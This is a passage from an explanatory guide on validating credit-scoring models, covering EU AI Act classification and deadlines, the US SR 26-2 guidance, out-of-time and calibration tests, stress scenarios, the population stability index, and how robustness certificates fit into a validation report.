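The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) quote the relevant category, point 5(b), which covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score, except those that detect financial fraud. Models that score only companies are therefore outside it. The Commission's help site for the AI Act also gives examples, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes how the draft treats models for bank capital.

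| Use of the model | High-risk under point 5(b)? |
|---|---|
| Scoring people for consumer credit or mortgages | Yes |
| A credit agency's scores, which others use to decide on loans or housing | Yes |
| Monitoring borrowers after the loan, for internal prudential purposes only | No |
| Valuing collateral only | No |
| Lending against a client's securities (margin credit) only | No |
| Calculating a bank's capital requirements | Typically not, unless the bank also uses the system to assess creditworthiness |

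A model used to monitor existing borrowers for early signs of distress is not high-risk under point 5(b), even though it may be one of the first to show the effects of a recession.

### When the duties apply, and the missing standards

An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed these duties. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027. A system already in use by then is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. (Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.)

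This exemption gives a lender a reason to keep an old model unchanged, even though a model trained on borrowers from several years ago may be the most affected by a shift. It may also be hard to tell whether retraining on newer loans counts as a significant change in design.

The delay is partly due to late harmonised standards, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The law firm COBALT notes that these standards are still in development, so lenders do not yet have a complete set to show what "appropriate" robustness means. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again.

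One international standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It doesn't cover tree ensembles, and an international standard does not by itself create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

For now, lenders have to choose their own evidence. The German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS suggests documenting a system's accuracy, error rates and limits, and keeping reports of robustness tests under difficult or imperfect conditions. Such a report could include a certificate, the results of an attack, or the results of a test with random errors.

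The Act also requires a plan for monitoring a system once it is in use. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for this plan, three months before the duties begin.

### The US guidance that replaced SR 11-7

SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter from April 2011, was the main US guidance on model risk until the Federal Reserve's *SR 26-2* (2026) replaced it on 17 April 2026. Papers that cite SR 11-7 as current guidance are therefore out of date. The Federal Reserve issued the new text jointly with two other bank supervisors, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

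The old guidance, still available from the FDIC (2024), advised banks, where appropriate, to check that small changes in inputs did not cause unexpectedly large changes in outputs. Certificates are well suited to this check. The guidance also noted that varying several inputs at once could reveal unexpected interactions, and it recommended testing extreme values.

The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* lists examples of testing such as evaluating a model on data from outside the training sample or period, comparing assumptions and methods, and looking critically at the data. It has no passage on small input changes. The consultancy KPMG points out that the guidance has no prescriptive requirements for testing performance, sensitivity or stability.

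The guidance is not binding, and supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from it. They can still act if a bank manages its models so poorly that it engages in unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers conventional machine learning, such as boosted trees, but not generative AI. The OCC says the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, so more guidance may follow.

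The guidance includes two checks that bear directly on distribution shift, and certificates provide neither. Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with real outcomes, and ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when clients, products or market conditions change.

### Tests on later loans

Validators check a model, ideally without a stake in the result. Their most direct test for distribution shift is the out-of-time test, which measures the model's performance on loans made after the training period.

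This test always leaves out the newest loans, because their outcomes aren't yet known. If a model predicts default within 24 months, the newest loans with complete outcomes in October 2026 are from October 2024. A model trained on loans up to the end of 2023 can be tested on only ten months of later loans. If those months were calm, a good result is weak evidence of how the model would perform in a recession. The 2011 guidance warned that risk estimates can become too optimistic in benign conditions.

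A calibration check compares predicted default rates with actual ones. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 10% chance of default, and 150 default instead of the expected 100. If defaults are independent, chance alone would typically move the count by about 9 or 10, so the model clearly underestimates the risk. A model can fail this check and still rank borrowers well, as Shoeibi and colleagues' models did on LendingClub's later loans. In that case, the lender may only need to adjust the probabilities.

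### Stress scenarios and perturbation tests

A stress scenario changes the inputs as a downturn might. The simple loan score used earlier is 100 minus the debt-to-income ratio minus half the card utilisation, and the lender approves applicants who score 50 or above. An applicant with a ratio of 30% and utilisation of 20% scores 60. If the applicant's income falls by a fifth and utilisation rises to 30%, the ratio becomes 37.5% and the score falls to 47.5, so the lender would decline.

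The validator should want this change of decision, because the applicant's finances have worsened. A certificate with a perturbation set that includes the stress scenario would prove that the model makes the same decision in a downturn.

The scenario also assumes that the relationship between inputs and defaults hasn't changed. To allow for concept shift, the validator has to assume higher default rates for the same rows, for example by applying the increase from a past recession.

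A perturbation test makes small changes to each row and counts how many decisions flip. The changes are often random, so the test can miss rare failures. If 1% of the possible changes would flip a decision, 100 random changes have a 37% chance of missing all of them.

### The population stability index

Validators can detect a change in the mix of applicants before any outcomes are known. A standard measure is the population stability index (PSI). The validator divides the scores into bands and compares the share of applicants in each band at training time, $p_i$, with the current share, $q_i$:

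$$\text{PSI}=\sum_i (q_i-p_i)\,\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

| Score | Share in training | Share now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × 0.405 = 0.041 |
| 50 to 59 | 25% | 30% | 0.05 × 0.182 = 0.009 |
| 60 to 69 | 30% | 25% | −0.05 × −0.182 = 0.009 |
| 70 or above | 25% | 15% | −0.10 × −0.511 = 0.051 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.110 |

By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a major change, so this result calls for a closer look. Small samples can raise the index by chance. With ten bands, a large training sample and 100 new applicants, the index averages about 0.09 even if the population has not changed.

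The formula for the index doesn't include outcomes. If layoffs double the chance of default in every band but the mix of applicants stays the same, the index is exactly 0. Many validators also calculate it for each input column, but that doesn't help because those columns haven't changed either. The share of applicants with certified decisions also stays the same, so a monthly report could show a low index and a high certified share while losses are already rising.

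The index can also raise a false alarm. If a new sales channel brings in many applicants who are easy to classify, the index rises even though accuracy may improve.

### Where a certificate fits

The table shows what a certificate can contribute to each requirement or test.

| Requirement or test | What a certificate adds | What the lender still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience to errors (Article 15, paragraph 4) | Proof for every input error within stated limits | Evidence that real errors stay within the limits, and checks for faults elsewhere in the system |
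| Adversarial examples (Article 15, paragraph 5) | Proof, if the limits cover what an attacker can change | Protection against other attacks, such as tampering with the training data |
| Declared accuracy (Article 15, paragraph 3) | Nothing by itself | Accuracy on cases with known outcomes |
| Consistent performance (Article 15, paragraph 1) | Proof that errors in new applications don't flip certified decisions | Accuracy and calibration on later loans |
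| Outcomes analysis (US guidance) | Nothing | Later outcomes |
| Ongoing monitoring (US guidance) | The share of new applicants whose decisions are certified | Drift measures and later outcomes |

A certificate is stronger evidence for sensitivity analysis than random tests, because it covers every combination of changes in the perturbation set. A bank can still include sensitivity analysis in its validation, although the new US guidance no longer describes it.

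A bank that buys its model from a vendor may be unable to compute certificates. Most verifiers need the model's weights or trees, and the Federal Reserve acknowledges that vendors may withhold code, data and methodology. The bank then has to rely on the vendor's certificates or run perturbation tests that only query the model. Under the amended AI Act, a company that builds a high-risk system with someone else's model must agree in writing with the supplier on the technical access it needs to comply. That agreement could include the access a verifier needs.

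### What a validation report should state

"Certified accuracy of 76% at a radius of 0.1" is almost meaningless without further details. A useful entry in a validation report would look more like this invented example:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and date | Version 3, boosted trees, unchanged since March 2026; certificates computed in September 2026 |
| Perturbation set | True income up to $4,000 below the stated figure, card utilisation up to 5 points above the recorded one, all other fields fixed |
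| Norm and radius | $\ell_\infty$ radius of 1 after dividing each change by its limit; only changes in the stated directions |
| Source of the limits | Audit of 1,200 applications from 2025 |
| Verifier | Sound; limit of 60 seconds per case; timeouts (3% of cases) count as uncertified |
| Test population | 8,000 approved loans made from January to June 2024, after the training period |
| Outcome | Default within 24 months, which 12% of borrowers reached |
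| Accuracy | 88.7% (96% of those who repaid, 35% of defaulters) |
| Certified accuracy | 75.6% (83% of those who repaid, 21% of defaulters) |

The separate figures for defaulters are essential because a model that approved everyone would have a certified accuracy of 88% on these loans, which is higher than that of the lender's model.

The test population and date show which people and period the figures cover. The example covers approved loans from the first half of 2024, so it provides no estimate for declined applicants or people who apply in 2026. The entry for the source of the limits needs a date for the same reason.

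The lender has to recompute the certificates if it retrains the model, changes the cut-off or alters how the system fills in missing fields. When a new group of loans reaches 24 months, the validator can update the accuracy and certified accuracy side by side without changing the model or the limits.
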